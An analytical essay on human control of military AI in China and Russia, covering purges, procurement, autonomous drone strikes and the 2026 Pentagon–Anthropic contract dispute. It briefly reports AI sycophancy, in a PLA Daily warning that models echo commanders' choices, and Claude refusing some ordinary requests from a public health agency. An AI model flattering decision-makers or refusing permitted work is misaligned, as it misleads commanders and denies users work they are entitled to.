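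These articles make two different arguments for human command. Some say commanders must decide because a machine cannot bear responsibility, a reason that better software does not affect. Others say the software is not yet good enough, so their promise of human command weakens with every improvement, and AI has improved enormously since 2023. Under Jaehwan Lim's keywords, both kinds of article would count as affirming the commander's authority if they used the right phrases. Takagi had to follow the arguments, so his study is the better guide to how long the promise might last, although it covers only one year.

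Takagi also argues that Chinese theorists are aware of the dangers. They wrote about weapons that escape control, biased training data, unintended first strikes and crises that move faster than politicians can. They wanted AI regardless, because they expected it to create a new form of war whose rules China could set. One article suggested that some problems of conventional warfare might disappear, just as horse manure stopped being a serious problem in London once the motor car arrived. The comparison is weak for training data, because an army that relies more on AI will need more good data than before.

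### The definition China gave the United Nations

China has been more exact abroad. In a working paper of July 2022 for the UN expert group, it divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. Unacceptable weapons have five basic characteristics, which China had first listed in 2018:

1. They carry enough explosive or other means to kill.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control during the entire process of carrying out the task.
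3. Nobody can stop them once they have started.
4. They kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. They learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what people expected.

Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous but remain under human control, so that people can suspend them at any time.

Readers usually take the definition to require all five characteristics, although the wording leaves some room for doubt. Read this way, it covers almost no weapons, and it excludes the captain's drones. They are lethal, and nobody could stop them after the jamming began, but the captain's unit supervised them for the first ten minutes, they attacked only tracked vehicles, and their software did not change in flight. Few generals would want a weapon with all five characteristics, because it would endanger their own troops as much as the enemy.

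The description of acceptable weapons is much stricter. Nobody could suspend the sixth drone once it had lost its link, so it was not acceptable either. Like most weapons that armies want for use under jamming, it falls between acceptable and unacceptable. The paper does not settle how to treat such weapons, and whether China's position would restrain anyone depends on that.

### What the army has tried to buy

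Procurement records provide evidence about the PLA that does not depend on its own assurances. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, and had the model translate them. They then read a large subset themselves and checked the original Chinese.

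The army wanted software that would predict social unrest and political tensions from news, social media and business data. It also wanted help allocating resources and setting military objectives. One request was for a system that could match intelligence from many sources to a target's location. Another was for controlling more than 80 aircraft or other airborne systems at once, across more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues note that such systems can centralise command. A headquarters with one might draw the boxes itself and leave the captain to launch the drones.

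Most of the requests involved small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so many were probably experiments. The collection contains no classified documents and no requests for major weapons. The analysts did not count requests by purpose, because many had several purposes or gave too little detail. The requests don't show whether a product worked or whether a unit now uses it. The originals are no longer online, so other researchers will find them hard to check.

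The same analysts wrote in *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article, that China's leaders do not trust the army's chain of command, and that the PLA may be tempted to use AI as an alternative to its "weak, inexperienced officer corps". They warned that relying too much on the software could lead the army to misread diplomatic and military signals.

The requests support the first half of this argument better than the second. They show that the army wants decision-support software, but specifications for planning tools rarely include the buyer's reasons. The United States buys such tools too, even though many of its officers have combat experience. Evidence of the motive has to come from elsewhere, such as the fact that China has not fought a major war since 1979.

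"Distrust" of officers can also mean doubt about their competence or about their loyalty. A leader who doubts their competence can leave them in charge and give them software that offers better advice, but one who doubts their loyalty needs software that reports to the capital or operates without them. The *Foreign Affairs* article is mostly about competence. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that continued corruption among senior officers could lead the leadership to seek AI command systems as a way around potential disloyalty. Of the requests described here, the one for remote control of 80 aircraft is the most useful for that purpose, though an army with loyal officers might want it too.

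### A commission of two

On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced that it was investigating two members of the Central Military Commission, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, for serious violations of discipline and law. Zhang was a vice-chairman, second only to Xi, and Liu ran the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. Jaehwan Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Some analysts think they had quarrelled with Xi over the pace of modernisation, but the real reason remains uncertain.

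The formal removals took most of the year. On 28 August the legislature's standing committee removed Zhang and Liu from the state commission, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). Zhong Shaojun, who formerly ran the commission's General Office, lost his seat in the legislature at the same time. The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reports that the Politburo had expelled Zhang and Liu from the party and the military by 23 September. The party's Central Committee confirmed the changes in October.

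Of the six officers Xi appointed to the commission in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin remains. He spent his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. The Central Committee promoted him to the Politburo on 29 October. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) confirmed that he and Xi were then the commission's only members. No new appointment had become public by early December.

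A party committee is supposed to decide collectively, and Jaehwan Lim argues that a committee of two cannot. In August he suggested two reasons why Xi might tolerate the vacancies. Xi may accept some loss of readiness in return for political reliability, or he may regard the commission as largely ceremonial now that the Chairman Responsibility System sends decisions through him and his staff. Lim also wrote that a single meeting of the Central Committee could fill the seats. The Central Committee has since met and apparently left them empty. This strengthens Lim's view that Xi can tolerate the vacancies, though Xi may not have found enough generals he trusts.

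China's Central Military Commission now has only two members, Xi and a former investigator with no experience of running a battle. If software recommended an attack to Xi, the former investigator would be the only other person on the commission who could question it.

### Testing the two predictions

Hill and Gerras expected Chinese leaders to want autonomous systems, while Talmadge's work on coups suggests that rulers will resist weapons that a captain controls if they fear their officers.

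The headquarters software fits both accounts, because it would reduce the number of officers Xi has to trust, as Hill and Gerras expect, and keep decisions at the top, as Talmadge's frightened rulers prefer. Weapons for the field are a better test. According to the *Foreign Affairs* article, the PLA is developing swarms of drones that identify targets and coordinate attacks, and has asked for large quantities of small, cheap drones. A ruler who mainly feared his captains would be slow to buy these weapons.

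Talmadge's other signs of coup-proofing are also mixed. Xi has removed experienced generals and left an investigator as the only vice-chairman. In spring 2026 he sent senior officers on ten weeks of political retraining, where they studied his works and examined their own failings. But the PLA also holds large joint exercises around Taiwan, which a ruler afraid of a coup would probably restrict. These exercises fit Talmadge's view that strong party regimes have little to fear from their officers.

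There is fairly good evidence that China's leadership wants to centralise control, but only weak evidence that it fears a coup. This favours Hill and Gerras's expectation about what China will buy, but it does not yet refute the other prediction, because prototypes are little guide to delegation. If the PLA fields its swarms but lets only theatre headquarters set their limits, both sides will have been partly right.

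CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI* suggests that the PLA's centralised habits could also hold back its use of decision-support systems. If a regiment gets a recommendation in ten seconds but has to wait an hour for permission to act, it gains very little from the system's speed.

### How fear could reach the software

Jaehwan Lim argues that the purges could damage the very systems that are supposed to make up for them. The argument has several steps.

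An officer whose superiors have disappeared becomes afraid to report bad news, so the unit's report overstates its readiness. Headquarters combines that report with many others, and the totals go into a database. A decision-support system that was trained on the database, or that uses it to assess the army's current state, recommends an operation that the units cannot carry out. The leader sees a precise figure and cannot tell that it includes a report inflated out of fear.

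Suppose a landing needs 70 working boats, and each of ten units has ten boats, six of which work. If the officers merely miscount, some will report five and others seven, and the total will be close to the true figure of 60. If they are afraid and all report eight, the software will count 80 boats and indicate that the landing can go ahead. More such reports would not help, because the errors all point in the same direction. Even good software cannot correct one-sided errors without some other source of information.

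The commissar is supposed to be that other source. But a commissar's report adds nothing to the commander's if both officers fear the same thing. They share responsibility for the unit, so a report that four boats are broken reflects badly on both. Commissars also have their own reasons to be afraid. Miao Hua, who headed the department in charge of political work, lost his party and military posts in October 2025.

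Software that relies on sensors is less exposed to false reports. A program that tracks submarines learns mostly from sound recordings, and a drone that looks for tanks learns from pictures, so a false readiness report would not affect either. Jaehwan Lim concludes that the danger is greatest for the planning and advisory systems that might make up for a distrusted officer corps. But sensor-based weapons are not entirely safe, because a tester who is afraid to embarrass a general can falsify the results of a drone's snow trials as easily as a count of boats.

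Sensors could help expose the lies. If the boats recorded their own engine hours, an inspector could see which boats had not moved for months. Xi might then learn more from the machines than from the officers, which would be a good reason to buy the machines. This would work only if the officers could not tamper with the recorders.

The first steps of the argument have some support. Disciplinary regulations that the commission issued at the end of 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", which suggests that both occur. References to fabricated data in the *PLA Daily* rose from six in 2025 to 24 in the first half of 2026. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) likewise describes subordinates who filter intelligence to suit their leaders.

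The later steps are conjecture, because no public evidence shows that false reports have corrupted a particular Chinese system or that Xi has relied on a corrupted one. It is unclear how much of the false reporting the purges caused. Corrupt officers had reasons to lie before anyone investigated them, and the extra references in 2026 may reflect a campaign against fabrication as much as an increase in it.

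Jaehwan Lim found some 340 articles in the newspaper that link AI to the quality or management of data. The writers know, for example, that skewed training data can make a model direct fire at secondary targets. But no article in his collection connects fear of the purges with the data that military AI needs. Lim suggests that either Chinese officers have not noticed the problem or they cannot mention it in print because that would mean blaming the chairman's own campaign. He does not choose between these explanations. The second seems more likely, given how well the officers understand the technical side, but in either case they cannot use the newspaper to work out a remedy.

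Chinese military writers are allowed to discuss AI "sycophancy", the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. The South China Morning Post reports on a *PLA Daily* article that warned that a model might validate a choice the commander had already made and ignore the alternatives. The article traced the problem to training methods and human feedback. A staff officer who hopes to survive a purge has a similar incentive to agree with the commander, so a commander advised by both would hear the same opinion from each.

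### Whether the damage will last

Jaehwan Lim reports that Joel Wuthnow, an American specialist on the PLA, considers the disruption temporary. Some evidence supports this view. In July 2026 Xi promoted two officers to full general. By 7 August newly promoted generals had taken charge of key commands, although many other senior posts still appeared to have acting or unconfirmed holders, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026). New theatre commanders appeared at a meeting in Beijing in the autumn, but outsiders had to identify them from their insignia and seats, according to The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026). The party will probably renew the commission after its congress in autumn 2027.

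Neil Thomas of the Asia Society Policy Institute believes that Xi accepts some short-term harm because he expects a more disciplined and capable army later. An officer who bought a promotion or took a bribe for faulty equipment will falsify records to hide it. Removing such officers could also make the army's reports more accurate, if their replacements can admit faults without being treated as disloyal.

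That condition is hard to meet during a purge. New officers fill the empty posts fairly quickly, but they have seen what happened to their predecessors and owe their rank to Xi, whom they would have to contradict. Wuthnow expects the greater danger in the late 2020s, when the PLA will have better-qualified commanders with less standing to resist Xi if he is too optimistic about a war. The advisory software may also be much better by then, and a plan that Xi favours could reach him with support from able generals and from the software's analysis, both based on the same count of boats.

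## Tracing delegation and its checks in the Russian armed forces

Russia keeps most of its rules on military AI secret, but its diplomats have told the United Nations that they would hold the official who assigned the mission responsible for the captain's drones.

The main domestic text is a "concept" for developing and using weapons with AI, which Russia adopted in July 2022. Katarzyna Zysk's *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* (Defense AI Observatory, 2023) notes that it appears to be classified. Bendett (2023), in *Russian military debates AI development and use*, found only one public defence ministry document that dealt with AI across the forces, released that March. Bendett writes that it enshrines human control over many aspects of military AI. Officials said at the time that the human commander always makes the final decision, though some Russian experts thought the military intended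 to hand combat decisions to machines eventually.

### Control at the planning stage

Russia's papers for the UN are much more informative. Russia declared in 2021 that it was committed to human control of autonomous weapons but reserved the choice of "forms and methods", and it has kept to that position. It added in its 2024 paper that states can ensure control "by means other than direct control". They can limit a weapon's targets, area, mission duration or scale of use. They can also make it more reliable, test it in real conditions, allow only trained people to operate it, and provide a way to intervene and switch it off.

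The limits in the captain's plan would satisfy much of this list before take-off. The captain assigned the mission and ordered the launch, so the captain would answer for the result. Nobody needed to approve the vehicle as a target before the sixth drone struck it. According to the 2025 paper from the Russian Federation, control depends on the information available when a person decides to use force. If that person decides at the planning stage, control depends on how well they can foresee what the drone will encounter.

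The requirement for a means of deactivation looks stricter but has two gaps. First, the papers say a weapon's control system should allow intervention but do not require the link to work throughout the flight. Second, the intervention may come from a human operator "or the upper-level control system", which could be read to include other software. The papers list continuous monitoring by an operator who can end the mission only among the measures that "could" reduce risk.

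Russia also defines lethal autonomous weapons narrowly. The 2024 paper limits the term to fully autonomous unmanned equipment "other than ordnance" that works without any operator involvement. Russia could therefore argue that the drones in the valley were not autonomous weapons, either because a drone that explodes on its target counts as ordnance or because the captain's unit had supervised the flight for ten minutes.

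Russia is not unusual in accepting control through planning, since the American directive also lets a commander set limits and launch. Russia's papers are clearer than the directive about responsibility, because they name the official who assigns the mission as the responsible human. But they do not specify who must approve a type of weapon before that official receives it, or who investigates the official afterwards. In June 2026 Russia pointed out that the treaty rule requiring legal reviews of new weapons does not oblige a state to disclose the results.

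The same paper objects to international standards of "reliability, explainability and traceability" as subjective and outside the law, although it lists greater reliability as a form of human control. Russia apparently accepts reliability as a goal to pursue by its own methods, but not as a test that others could apply. An outside inspector would need traceability most, because without it there may be no way to connect a strike with the official accountable for it.

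### From the General Staff to the drone unit

Orders for the war in Ukraine run from President Vladimir Putin through the defence minister and the General Staff, which plans and directs operations. Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, took personal command of the war in January 2023. Andrey Belousov, an economist with no military career, became defence minister in May 2024 and began reorganising how the forces acquire and use drones.

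Belousov's first large project was the Rubicon Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies, which he formally created in August 2024. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026), by Rob Lee and Dmytro Putiata, describes a single organisation that carries out research, buys equipment, trains crews and sends them into combat. Rubicon belongs to a defence ministry directorate for advanced research and special projects. It grew from 1,450 people in 2025 to about 5,000 in 2026, which lowered the standard of its recruits and made its frontline units harder to supply.

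Rubicon already combines the jobs that the planned American Autonomous Warfare Command would. In both cases, combining them gains speed but risks having the people who want a software change also judge whether it is safe. Russia has published no requirement for outside approval like the American senior review.

The Unmanned Systems Forces are a separate branch for drones in the air, on land and at sea. Belousov announced the plan in December 2024, and the branch's deputy commander declared it formally established in November 2025. Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on the work of Polish analyst Ireneusz Kulesza, names Colonel General Denis Lyamin as the branch's commander. It places five of the branch's brigades under military districts and their groupings at the front, and a sixth under the airborne forces. Two others, Varyag and Grom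 Kaskad, belong to the reserve of the supreme commander-in-chief. The chain of command for at least four more brigades is still unconfirmed.

The president's title on a drone reserve is, on its own, weak evidence of coup-proofing. Soviet commanders long kept artillery in a central reserve so they could send it wherever the fighting was heaviest, and drone brigades could serve the same purpose.

The wider reorganisation fits either of the earlier predictions about rulers who fear a coup. Belousov has increased the ministry's control over drones, as Hill and Gerras would expect. But the front is far from the capital and the war is long, so by Talmadge's argument even a ruler who fears a coup could delegate there. Russia does not publish who can change a drone's target list, so outsiders cannot tell which prediction is right.

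Some of the supply chain begins outside the ministry. Early in the war, volunteer groups, small firms and regional governments supplied many of the small drones, often directly to units they knew. In Novgorod, for example, a volunteer-founded centre called Ushkuynik developed a drone steered through a fibre-optic cable, with help from the regional authorities. Direct supply is quick and keeps the makers in touch with the users. But a captain could also receive a drone whose software no ministry official had examined, so Belousov's centralisation could improve control over what reaches the front.

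Centralizing control of drone units has not been easy for Russia. Dowling's *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization* describes an attempt to expand elite drone units through a central command while the area that drones make deadly stretches up to 25 kilometres from the line of contact. A headquarters that tried to decide everything across an area that deep would soon be overwhelmed. It is also unclear who would prevail if a Rubicon detachment disagreed with the general in charge of its sector.

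### What the drones can do

According to TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention* (2025), Belousov told the ministry's board in December 2025 that deliveries of drones with "automatic target acquisition and autonomous navigation" had begun and would increase exponentially in 2026. The following June, the newspaper *Аргументы и факты* (2026) carried his account of AI functions already in use, including target capture. On the same day, he said that the new unmanned troops were three times as effective as conventional units, according to Sputnik's *Russian Unmanned Systems Troops More Effective Than Conventional Units* (2026). TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems* reports that the state armaments programme for 2027 to 2036 provides for wide use of AI.

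These claims come from the minister responsible for the programme, and they are vague about the most important function, "target acquisition". The term can mean that an operator picks a vehicle on a screen and the drone follows it for the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the link. It can also mean that the drone finds a vehicle nobody has picked. Only the second kind of drone is an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. Navigation is a separate function. The Molfar Intelligence Institute (2026), a Ukrainian investigative group, points out in *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons") that American Tomahawk missiles were already navigating in the 1980s by comparing camera images of the ground with stored pictures.

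Molfar writes that Russia uses drones and missiles that lock on to targets automatically and continue after losing contact with the operator. Molfar relies on Ukrainian intelligence reports for its information about weapons that search for and choose their own targets.

Some of this intelligence comes from wreckage. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described the remains of a small attack drone, the V2U. It contained a Chinese minicomputer built around a module from the American company Nvidia, powerful enough to analyse video on board. The agency concluded that the drone could search for and select targets by itself.

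Such parts are good evidence of what a drone could do, because designers would not put an expensive computer in a disposable weapon without a reason, but they do not show how a crew used it on a particular day. The software may have been steering by landmarks while an operator chose the target. To rule that out, investigators would need to recover the program and its records from the drone's memory, or show that the drone had no working radio link when it attacked. The wreckage also rarely shows what limits the crew had set, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether the planner carefully restricted the attack area or left it open.

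Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president who specialises in drones and radio, said in September 2026 that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in this field. The Russian state outlet RT (2026) reported in *Такие технологии Россия применяет давно* ("Russia has long used such technology") that he named the V2U and a new version of the Molniya drone as autonomous, and said Russian software could recognise soldiers by the weapons they carry. His account is consistent with the wreckage. RT had reason to publicise a Ukrainian's praise for Russian drones, but an adviser in Kyiv gains little by admitting that his own side is behind, unless he hopes to win more money for its programmes.

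The most serious case so far is an attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, an opinion article that draws on reporting by *The New York Times*, writes that a drone with no connection to its operator chose its own targets and killed three civilians. Dubow says this may have been the first time Russia deployed a drone whose onboard AI made all targeting and detonation decisions. Three months earlier, Gerald Mako had written in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) that a human commander still made the final decision to attack, which is no longer always true if Dubow's account is right.

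Under Russia's own papers, the loss of the link would not excuse anyone. An official assigned that drone its mission and decided that it could search for targets in or near a city. An investigator would ask what the official set it to look for, what the official knew about its error rate, and who let the official use it there.

### Who watches the officers

Several organisations watch Russian officers. The most feared is the Federal Security Service (FSB), the main domestic security agency, which answers to the president rather than the army. It posts military counterintelligence officers throughout the forces. They report through their own service, so commanders cannot edit their reports. Under a presidential decree of February 2000, their tasks include catching spies, preventing attempts to overthrow the constitutional order, and fighting corruption and organised crime.

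FSB officers can reach the top of the defence ministry. In April 2024 they helped bring down Timur Ivanov, a deputy defence minister, whom a court later sentenced to 13 years in prison for embezzlement. More arrests of generals and senior officials followed. The FSB can detain the people it investigates, whereas the American inspector general's findings against the defence secretary had no consequence. But the FSB failed to stop the Wagner company's mutiny in June 2023, even though mutiny is the danger it watches for most closely.

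A counterintelligence officer inspecting the V2U would have good reason to check whether its foreign computer contained a back door and whether anyone had stolen money from the contract. Those checks would not reveal that the software mistook tractors for gun carriages, because a loyal and honest engineer can make that error.

The Main Military-Political Directorate, which the ministry restored in 2018, has deputies beside commanders down to company level. They look after morale, discipline and patriotic education. They resemble China's political officers, but they are subordinate to the commander, and no party committee stands above them both. A Russian deputy who disliked the captain's box could advise against it or complain to the directorate, but could not insist on a joint decision.

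Military prosecutors enforce the law in the forces and belong to the national prosecution service, outside the defence ministry. Since 2022 they have brought thousands of cases against soldiers who left their units without permission. They sometimes also prosecute crimes against civilians. In November 2024 a military court in Rostov-on-Don gave life sentences for murder to two soldiers who had entered a house in the occupied town of Volnovakha and shot a family of nine. A court would find it harder to try an official whose drone killed the wrong people because of a badly written target description, and punishing the official would mean questioning how the army fights.

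Parliament has the formal power to ask such questions but seldom uses it. General Andrei Kartapolov went directly from running the political directorate to chairing the lower house's defence committee in 2021. His experience could have helped the committee understand the forces, but the move also put the recent head of one check in charge of another. Much of the military budget is secret, and legislators who want to keep their seats have little reason to embarrass the president's generals.

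Since March 2022, Russian journalists have risked up to 15 years in prison for spreading what a court considers false information about the armed forces. The law has closed off most independent reporting from inside Russia. Military bloggers, who support the war but often criticise how commanders fight it, still serve as a kind of fire alarm. Their patriotism gives them some protection, and soldiers send them complaints. In September 2024 they publicised the deaths near Pokrovsk of two experienced drone operators, known as Ernest and Goodwin, whose commander had broken up their drone unit and sent them into an infantry assault. Before the assault, the two had recorded a video accusing him of lying in his reports. Defence Minister Belousov ordered an inquiry, which shows that complaints publicised by bloggers can reach the minister.

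The bloggers could do this because the dead men were Russian soldiers with friends and followers. Nobody with similar standing speaks for the people Russian drones hit by mistake.

These bodies watch most closely for treason, theft, desertion and low morale. They check much less closely whether a drone's trials were honest, how often it confuses civilians with soldiers, or whether a planner has assigned it too large an area. The ministry has research institutes and testing centres able to study these questions, several of which Zysk describes, but they belong to the ministry that wants the weapons and do not publish failures. By contrast, the American testing office, even at half its former size, reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary.

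### False reports from the front

Control at the planning stage depends on planners knowing what is happening at the front. But in Ukraine, Russian officers have repeatedly told their superiors what they wanted to hear.

In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, American officials released intelligence that Putin's advisers were misinforming him about his army's poor performance because they were afraid to tell him the truth. Their government supported Ukraine, which is a reason for caution, but Russia's advance on Kyiv had plainly relied on false assumptions about how Ukrainians would respond.

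In November 2024 Russian military bloggers reported that the ministry had removed General Gennady Anashkin, who commanded forces in eastern Ukraine, after subordinates claimed to have captured villages near Siversk that Ukraine still held. According to the bloggers, commanders then rushed soldiers in to take the villages so that the reports would become true. The soldiers attacked with little support because headquarters' maps already showed the villages as Russian-held. The ministry did not publicly confirm this explanation for his removal.

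A year later, on 20 November 2025, Gerasimov publicly and wrongly told Putin that Russian troops had taken the town of Kupiansk. On 12 December President Volodymyr Zelensky filmed himself at the sign on the edge of the town, while Ukrainian troops were retaking much of it. Russian officials still insisted that Russia held Kupiansk. Gerasimov may have deceived Putin or been deceived by his own subordinates, but either way the claim was very hard to withdraw once he had announced it to the president.

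The case of Ivan Popov suggests why officers lie. In July 2023 Popov, the general commanding the 58th Army in southern Ukraine, complained to his superiors about heavy losses and the lack of equipment to locate enemy artillery. The ministry dismissed him. In 2024 investigators arrested him for fraud, and in April 2025 a military court sentenced him to five years in prison. He denied the charge. The fraud case may have been sound, but other generals could easily conclude that he lost his career because he spoke candidly.

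The compliance condition can be adapted to this choice, here with invented figures. Suppose an officer who admits a failure has a 40 per cent chance of a ruined career, which counts as a loss of 10, so honesty carries an expected penalty of 4. If headquarters discovers three in ten false reports and punishes six in ten of those, lying carries an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.6 × 10 = 1.8, so the officer lies. Headquarters could make honesty the safer choice by discovering more than two thirds of all lies, or by cutting the chance of punishment for an honest admission below 18 per cent. The second is probably easier, but it requires leaders who can hear bad news without looking for somebody to blame.

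Drones help expose lies because their cameras record who is in a village, but officers adapt. When superiors began to expect video of captured places, some commanders sent small groups forward to raise a flag in front of a drone's camera, then used the genuine footage to claim falsely that they had captured the village.

Russian habits of command increase the damage. Luzin wrote in *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army*, before the full-scale invasion, that the leadership distrusts its forces and that officers pass decisions upwards. In autumn 2020 the national defence centre in Moscow directly managed a peacekeeping unit's journey from its base on the Volga to an airfield. A commander in Moscow who sets search boxes for a valley in Ukraine depends on reports to know what is in them. If a unit falsely reports that it has taken a village, the commander will move the box past the village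 and leave the defenders untouched. If local officials claim that the civilians have left when many have stayed, the commander may let the drones attack any vehicle on the road.

Luzin also expected officers either to follow a system's recommendations mechanically, handing responsibility to the machine, or to ignore the system as irrelevant to their battle. Russia's UN papers rule out handing responsibility to the machine in principle, since the official who orders the attack remains responsible. In practice, an officer who followed a recommendation based on false reports could blame the reports, and the people who wrote them could blame pressure from their superiors.

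### A person at the controls

Many of the worst drone attacks of this war involved no failure of human control. The small first-person-view drones that both sides use carry a camera, and a pilot watches the picture until the drone hits. If a fibre-optic cable replaces the radio, jamming cannot break the link, so the pilot can turn the drone away at any moment. The pilot is a human in the loop by anyone's definition. This control also allows the "timely intervention" that Russia recommends at the UN, as Mako notes.

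Russian pilots have used such drones to hunt civilians. In 2025 the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian forces had committed the crime against humanity of murder by killing civilians with drones in and around Kherson, a city on the front line. The commission interviewed residents and examined hundreds of videos, many of which Russian channels had posted. It found that pilots had pursued people travelling on foot, by bicycle and by car, and had struck ambulances. Residents called the attacks a "human safari". The commission later extended its findings to other regions along the Dnipro river and described the attacks as part of a coordinated state policy.

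Mako reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025. The figures come from the annual count published in January 2026 by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, which confirms each casualty individually. The mission recorded 226 killed and 1,528 injured in 2024, so total casualties rose by 120 per cent. Mako gives the figures in a passage about Russian drones, but they cover both sides of the front line. Most of the casualties occurred in areas under Ukrainian control, where the drones were Russian, but Ukrainian drones caused some, in occupied territory. The count includes accidents as well as deliberate attacks and omits cases the mission could not confirm.

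Russia denies attacking civilians. Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, has said repeatedly that Russian forces strike only military and military-linked targets. Russia told the UN in 2025 that its armed forces "adhere strictly" to the law of war. Its diplomats accuse Ukraine of killing civilians with drones in Russia and the occupied territories, an accusation that UN figures partly support. But these denials do not explain the videos from Kherson, and Russia does not recognise the commission of inquiry or answer its requests for information.

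In these attacks, control was the pilot's ability to aim the drone or turn it away, and restraint would have been the decision not to hit a cyclist. Better cameras and unbreakable links increase control, but they also make it easier for a pilot who wants to kill civilians to do so. If the pilots were disobeying orders, they were shirking, in Feaver's terms, and their superiors could stop them by punishing them. But if the commission is right about state policy, the pilots were doing what their principals wanted, and stricter obedience would not have protected civilians.

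Russia argues that autonomous weapons could reduce such harm. They do not tire or panic, and Russia's papers list the operator's "moral, religious, ethical attitudes" among the human factors that can make the use of weapons worse. The argument has some merit. A drone that attacked only tracked vehicles would not have attacked the cyclists in Kherson, whatever its crew felt about them. But the same attitudes can lead a pilot to spare a target that an officer has ordered destroyed. Software without those attitudes would attack any moving car if the officer's description of a target included it.

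## Where the company that supplies the AI stands in the chain

The captain in the valley and everyone who gives the captain orders work for the state. The engineers who trained the drone's software may work for a company, which has owners, other customers and its own opinions. The company is an agent of the government that pays it, but it shapes the drone before any officer sets a limit.

Unlike a rifle maker, the maker of a large language model, software that works with text and can carry out tasks, has some say in how soldiers use its product. The company trains the model to decline certain requests and may forbid others by contract. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the company may also be able to change it overnight or switch it off. Suppliers of satellite internet have the same power. In September 2022 Elon Musk, who held no military rank, refused a Ukrainian request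 to activate his Starlink network as far as Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet.

A supplier can have one of these powers without the others. The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, was partly about which powers Anthropic had.

### What Anthropic could do to its model

The fullest public account of the supplier's position is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

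Those two limits existed only in writing. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked the model, and it could not alter the model or shut it down after delivery. A delivered model stays unchanged until a new one replaces it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test the replacement first. In March 2026 a senior Pentagon official told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. The government later dropped that argument and warned instead that the company might supply a new version that had been tampered with.

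Training gave the company more influence. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic helped fix the problem, but the case shows that a refusal learned in training takes effect wherever the model runs, without the company doing anything.

### From negotiation to litigation

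In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

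Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Judge Lin later pointed out that using the Act would imply that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation would imply that it was a danger to it.

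Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The armed forces kept using Claude in the meantime, reportedly including in the war with Iran, which began the following day.

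Michael wrote the risk assessment behind the formal designation, calling Anthropic a "hostile party". Two days later he emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on a contract.

The Pentagon had relied on two different statutes, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had not first given the company a chance to respond. She also found that the statute covered covert sabotage, not a supplier's open refusal of contract terms. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it while negotiating with the company. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier and rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded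 his constitutional powers.

The federal appeals court in Washington took a different view of the other statute, a 2018 law on supply chain security, and in April it declined to suspend the designation. The judges weighed one company's financial losses against courts managing the military's AI supply during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September they ruled two to one for the Pentagon (D.C. Circuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing authorised tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Frazier, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), objects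 that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points, although Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

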